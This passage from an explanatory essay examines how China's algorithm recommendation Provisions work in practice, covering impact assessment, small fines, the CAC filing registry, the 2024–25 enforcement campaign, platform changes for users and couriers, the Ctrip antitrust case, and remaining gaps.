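| Share of maximum | | 43% | 58% |
| Level | | II | III |

Most of the gap comes from the impact questions, which cover rights, health, economic interests and whether an effect can be reversed. A bad deadline can cost a courier money or get him injured, while a misleading article usually does less harm to any one reader. The questionnaire has no separate heading for influence over public debate, the first criterion in Article 23, so the two systems' results differ partly because they cover different harms.

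The level can also depend on the company's safeguards. If the dispatch operator earned 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the 15% deduction would cut its score from 98 to 83.3, or 49% of the maximum. That would put it at Level II, the same level as the feed.

This is only an analogy, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the requirement to systems that make or support administrative decisions, and a private news feed does neither. However, an earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites people outside government to use the tool for their own purposes, though some of its questions would fit a private company poorly.

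### Does assessment cover too much?

Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi write in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (2024) that, in practice, impact assessment covers too many kinds of algorithm and its methods aren't transparent enough. Two of the three work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute.

They recommend sorting algorithms by initial risk and focusing assessment on complex ones based on machine learning, especially when companies deploy them. Deciding which algorithms to assess itself takes some assessment, but a short screening could handle that. The emphasis on complexity is harder to defend. A rule that docks a courier's pay for every late order takes one line of code and could do more harm than a sophisticated model that recommends songs.

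They would have assessors examine an algorithm's input data and features, its goals and results, its safeguards, and how the company responds when people exercise their rights. Canada goes further by publishing its questions and scoring rules. But Jia doubts that a fixed list like Canada's can cover every problem, and worries that ready-made questions and answers will keep regulators from learning much. Canada's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system can look safer because the department knows less about it. Peer reviewers may catch this, but only at Level II or above.

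An outside check would help with both problems, if people can agree on how to do it. *数字平台算法审计* (2025), an article on auditing platform algorithms, proposes that state auditors lead, companies' own auditors handle daily supervision, and independent firms verify the results. It also acknowledges that detailed standards are still needed and that making an algorithm easy to audit can conflict with commercial interests.

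Assessments would be useful even if regulators followed Shen Weiwei and relied mainly on holding companies responsible after harm occurs. If a dispatch system caused an injury, a dated report would help a court or regulator work out what the company knew about the risk and whether it had tried to reduce it.

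## How have the Provisions been enforced?

Regulators have often relied on campaigns, warnings and orders to correct violations, and platforms have changed features in response. The fines in the Provisions are too small to deter a large company. When the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan in July 2026, it used the Anti-Monopoly Law.

### Small fines

Article 31 sets penalties for breaches of ten provisions. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, lists them as Articles 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26. They cover companies' internal checks, user tags, fake accounts and rigged rankings, the notice to users, the opt-out, complaints and filing.

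Unless a statute or administrative regulation sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning or public criticism and order the company to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the breach is serious, they suspend its "information updates" and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. A company that hides its opt-out switch but makes it visible by the deadline is therefore not fined, unless the regulator considers the breach serious.

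Meituan's revenue in 2024 was about 338 billion yuan, so it took in the equivalent of the maximum fine, 100,000 yuan, about every ten seconds. Suspension is a bigger threat, because a news or video app that couldn't add anything new for a week would lose far more than that in advertising.

Most of the other duties, including those on trending lists, minors, couriers and prices, fall under Article 32, which leaves penalties to other laws and rules. This makes it hard to count how often the Provisions are enforced, because an agency that acts against an unfair scheduling algorithm may cite a labour rule and not mention the Provisions.

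### What the registry reveals

The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and most were a single page with short answers under six headings. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found almost no meaningful detail in the filings. The microblogging site Weibo, for example, explained that for its trending list it adds a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

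Suppose a celebrity divorce scores 60, 30 and 30 on Weibo's three measures, with a coefficient of 0.5, and a factory fire scores 40, 20 and 20, with a coefficient of 0.8. The divorce gets (60 + 30 + 30) × 0.5 = 60 and the fire gets (40 + 20 + 20) × 0.8 = 64, so the fire ranks first. With a coefficient of 0.7, the fire would get 56 and rank second. A reader who sees the fire in second place can't tell whether the formula or an employee put it there, unless Weibo also reveals how it calculates the coefficient.

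Regulators receive more information than the public does. Sheehan and Du examined the registry's user manual and found that companies must name each dataset they used to train a model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload a security self-assessment, which stays secret and could be cursory or thorough. Companies don't appear to hand over their code.

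It is unclear how much the CAC can do with this information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. Sheehan and Du still think the registry is a useful start, because it helps officials notice what they don't know and ask for more information. They point out that China's early internet controls also looked clumsy, but the government tightened them until they served its purposes.

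The registry is less useful to the public. Sheehan and Du compare it to model cards, short public documents that describe an AI model and often report how well it works for different demographic groups. Citizens can't use the registry to check for bias in this way.

### Is a filing becoming a licence?

Under the Provisions, a company files after launching its service, and the CAC must accept the filing if the documents are complete. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), Liu Tianlong, a postgraduate law student, describes this as an attempt at "agile governance" that balances safety with innovation. He finds that the legal nature of filing is disputed, its required content is unclear and the public learns too little from it. He would treat filing as an "administrative fact", which presumably means that the regulator records what it receives without granting anything.

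Later rules make that view harder to maintain. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, China's rules on generative AI, synthetic media and labelling AI content all refer to this filing duty. So a company whose chatbot can sway public opinion needs the filing to comply with the newer rules as well as the Provisions.

This gives the CAC some of the power of a licensing authority. If it kept returning a chatbot company's documents as incomplete, the effect would be close to refusing a licence, even though Article 25 doesn't let it reject a complete filing because it objects to the algorithm. The CAC could probably do this most easily with the self-assessment report, since the Provisions don't specify what a complete one contains.

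### The algorithm campaigns

Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns, in which they choose a set of problems and press many companies to fix them by a deadline. The CAC ran one on algorithms in 2022, and Xu and Cheng include it in their account of 2022 as the year algorithm regulation took root.

A more detailed campaign began in November 2024. The four agencies that had issued the Provisions signed the notice for it on 12 November, according to Cai Ming's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide from the law firm Guantao. The CAC announced the campaign on 24 November, and it ran until 14 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* lists manipulated rankings, harm to gig workers and discriminatory pricing among the campaign's targets, and better services for minors and older people among its aims. The agencies also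 wanted platforms to deal with "information cocoons", the narrow feeds that the *People's Daily* website had criticised in 2017. On the day of the announcement, officials told platforms to correct algorithms that might exploit delivery workers, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024).

Companies had until 31 December to find and correct problems themselves, regulators verified the results in January, and a final assessment took place by mid-February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024). The agencies also issued a checklist. Cai explains that, for information cocoons, companies had to review how users choose their interests, how the company manages tags, whether its measures against addiction work, and how it protects personal information. An inspector can check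 these points more easily than compliance with the general wording of Article 8.

### What platforms said they had changed

Executives described their progress at a forum in Nanning on 30 March 2025. Guangming Online's *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025) reports that the CAC's content-governance bureau hosted the session, and that Guangming Online and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, organised it. The participants therefore had little reason to dwell on failures.

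Douyin's president said its recommendation model now has more than 100 goals, so it is less likely to keep pushing similar clips. This might help, depending on the goals. For example, a model that predicts likes, comments, shares and finished clips has four goals, but a cooking clip may score highest on all of them for a cooking fan.

Weibo's chief executive said that the number of top-ten trending topics hosted by media organisations had risen by 90% in the second half of 2024, and that they were the source of 96% of that year's trending topics on social and current affairs. These figures show that Weibo promotes more professional news, which is in line with Article 11, but they don't show that any user sees a wider range of views.

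Tencent described features that let users turn off personalisation, choose categories and see how varied their feed is. Meituan said it had published its rule for estimating delivery times and now gave a time range for difficult orders. It also planned to warn couriers after eight hours of work in a day and log them out after twelve.

On 22 May, the CAC announced findings and measures from the campaign (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*). The same day, Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that large platforms had started overhauling their algorithms, and that Douyin had added a tool for users to evaluate their content preferences.

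The platforms changed their products fairly quickly, but it is unclear whether feeds became more varied, since these figures come from the companies. Outside researchers could test this without much difficulty by setting up accounts that watch only cooking clips, counting the other subjects among the next hundred recommendations, and repeating the test after each change to the algorithm. China Central Television's *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”* (2025) quotes Liu Xingliang, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, who wants a dedicated algorithm regulator that would develop monitoring technology with research institutes.

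### Trending lists and public notices

In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the basic principles, aims and mechanisms of their algorithms, MLex reported in *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Article 16 had required almost the same disclosure since March 2022. The order suggests that some platforms had published too little for more than three years, or had put it where few people would find it.

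The following month, the Beijing regulator, under the CAC's guidance, penalised Weibo and the video app Kuaishou because celebrity gossip and trivia had filled their trending lists. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that the regulator issued warnings, ordered both companies to correct the problem by a deadline and held the people responsible to account. A penalty against the news app Toutiao was announced days later. *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'* (Jiang, 2025) says that the app had shown problematic items on its main list and pinned related topics to the top of its pages.

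Weibo was penalized less than six months after its chief executive had presented the trending list as a success. Perhaps the improvement faded after the campaign ended, or the figures did not include gossip.

The Kuaishou announcement cites the CAC's 2019 content rules and "other relevant regulations", according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025). This is consistent with Article 32, since Article 11 of the Provisions contains the duty to manage trending lists but the penalties must come from elsewhere. The Provisions can therefore have little visible role even in a case about a ranking algorithm.

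These cases also show that breaches get a quick public response when officials can easily see them. Any official can see gossip on a trending list, but an unfair price or a missing explanation may be visible only to the person affected.

### Changes for couriers and drivers

Some of the most concrete results have come in work scheduling. In September 2026, a deputy head of the Communist Party's Central Society Work Department said that officials had worked with eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the effort to 25 national and local ones in 2026. According to Science and Technology Daily's *开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* (2026), he said that unreasonable order assignments and unclear pay rules had improved, but he gave no measurements. Some places now stop counting delivery time while a courier waits at a red light, which addresses the danger that *Renwu* described in 2020.

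By 10 November 2026, 18 large companies in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcels had signed agreements on working conditions and algorithms. 中国青年网's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026) reports that the agreements cover more than 25 million workers. Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Sale dropped fines for late deliveries. The ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 wrote the local minimum hourly wage into their contracts, and the freight company Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%.

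The agreements also move decisions about who is at fault from software to human reviewers, and T3 must answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. The Provisions require neither. These measures give drivers a better chance of reversing a wrong decision than the complaints channel in Article 22 alone.

These are still promises, and the announcement doesn't specify who negotiated for the workers or what happens if a company breaks them. A company could also drop its lateness fines and then give late couriers fewer orders, which would cost them money in a less visible way.

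### Ctrip and the limits of Article 21

The market regulator began investigating Ctrip in January 2026. Wang Xiaoye (2026) explains in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* that the investigation mainly concerned Ctrip's interference in hotels' prices, including demands for the lowest price anywhere online and clauses that stop a hotel from undercutting Ctrip elsewhere. Personalised pricing was a secondary issue. One owner of more than ten guesthouse brands complained that Ctrip set or changed his prices. He also said that when he travels, he checks prices on two phones and books on the one showing the lower price.

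Ctrip's fine in July was nearly 52,000 times the maximum under the Provisions. But the regulator used a part of the Anti-Monopoly Law that applies only to companies with a dominant market position, and most of the case was about Ctrip's treatment of hotels. Article 21 of the Provisions protects customers of any platform from unreasonable price differences, but it has no penalty of its own.

Other rules now cover much of the same conduct as Article 21. Wang cites a 2024 State Council regulation that bars businesses from charging people different prices for the same thing on equal terms without their knowledge, and two sets of platform rules from December 2025 with similar wording. This wording is easier to apply than a ban on "unreasonable" differences, because an investigator can check whether the customer knew. However, a platform might try to comply by disclosing the practice in small print.

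Regulators also added to the rules in January 2026, when the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees the CAC, issued a trial list of things that algorithms on delivery, ride-hailing, shopping, travel and ticketing platforms must not do. Its specific prohibitions partly address Zhang's complaint in the 2024 fairness article that Chinese norms were hard to apply. By May, however, the CAC was reporting that some platforms fixed only selected problems or waited for their competitors to act first. Yicai's editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026) describes a cycle in which companies are punished, break the rules again and are punished again.

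A company may be acting rationally when it waits for its competitors to move first. If Meituan alone gave couriers more time, its deliveries would look slower than its rival's, and the Provisions set no fine of their own for neglecting couriers' rights. An enforcement campaign can help by making all companies move at once, but only while it lasts, whereas larger penalties would have a longer effect. Yicai reports that plans to amend the E-Commerce Law include fines in proportion to a company's size or gains (比例罚, literally "proportional penalties") and suspension of the business concerned.

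### Why users rarely get a judgment

Individual users have gained less from enforcement. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told *Xinmin Weekly* in 2023 that most people who suspect an algorithm has treated them unfairly doubt that the law is on their side and don't have time to find out. If a customer does sue over an inflated air fare, Liu said, a platform that expects to lose may offer the value of five or even ten tickets to avoid a judgment, and most people accept. These settlements are good for the customer, but they give courts fewer chances to decide what "unreasonable" means and leave later customers without rulings to cite.

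Obtaining evidence is a harder problem. In 2022 a law student who posted dance videos asked Liu for advice. Her videos usually got a few hundred views, until one got dozens of times more, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had labelled the video as sexually suggestive and pushed it to people who wanted such material. Liu and his colleagues concluded that the platform's logic, algorithms and labels would be very difficult to obtain as evidence.

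The Provisions wouldn't have helped her much. Article 17 would have let her delete tags attached to her own profile, but the label she suspected was on her video, and the tags that brought the audience were in other people's profiles. She could have argued that the algorithm had a "major influence" on her interests and asked for an explanation, but the platform would have first decided whether she was right.

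Better records would make such cases easier. CCTV News's *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026) reports that the market regulator's February 2026 antitrust compliance guidelines encourage platforms to combine technical checks with human review and to keep complete audit records when they correct an algorithm. The guidelines do not require these steps, and they are about competition. A user would also need a court or regulator to make the platform produce the records.

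### Fast regulation and its gaps

The best case for China's approach comes from Zhang Linghan (2026), a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, who argues in *Progressive AI regulation* that rapid, narrow rules aimed at visible problems let regulators keep up with technology and learn as they go. The delivery sector supports this argument. The Provisions' clause on couriers' rights was vague, but within five years large platforms had agreed to specific terms on fines, pay and appeals, possibly less time than it would have taken to write a single comprehensive law.

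Officials chose the problems and the deadlines, so a courier benefits when delivery work is on their list, while a dancer with a mislabelled video has to wait until someone in government takes an interest. The agreements with platforms also came after years of political pressure, so it is hard to know how much the Provisions contributed to them.

Zhang Xin's work discussed here doesn't assess how the Provisions have been enforced. The nearest standard it offers is in her 2021 article on impact assessment, which calls for companies' internal assessments to work together with external ones. The 2024–25 campaign did roughly that for twelve weeks, with company self-checks followed by official verification. Outside the campaigns, companies file self-assessments with the registry, but the public can't read them. Article 28 lets regulators inspect platforms but doesn't say how often they must. This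 is too little evidence to show that companies carry out serious assessments when no campaign is under way.

The Provisions also leave a gap around government algorithms. Article 2 limits them to internet information services, so they would cover a state news app with a personalised feed, but probably not software that an agency uses to decide which businesses to inspect or penalise. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, Zhang Qingbo (2025) warns that automated regulation can deny people the hearings and explanations they are owed. He proposes limits on what agencies may automate, human checks, audit trails and a right to refuse automated decisions. The gap will matter more if Zhang Xin is right that regulators will increasingly use AI to supervise AI, because a platform could then face a penalty that began with an algorithm outside the Provisions.
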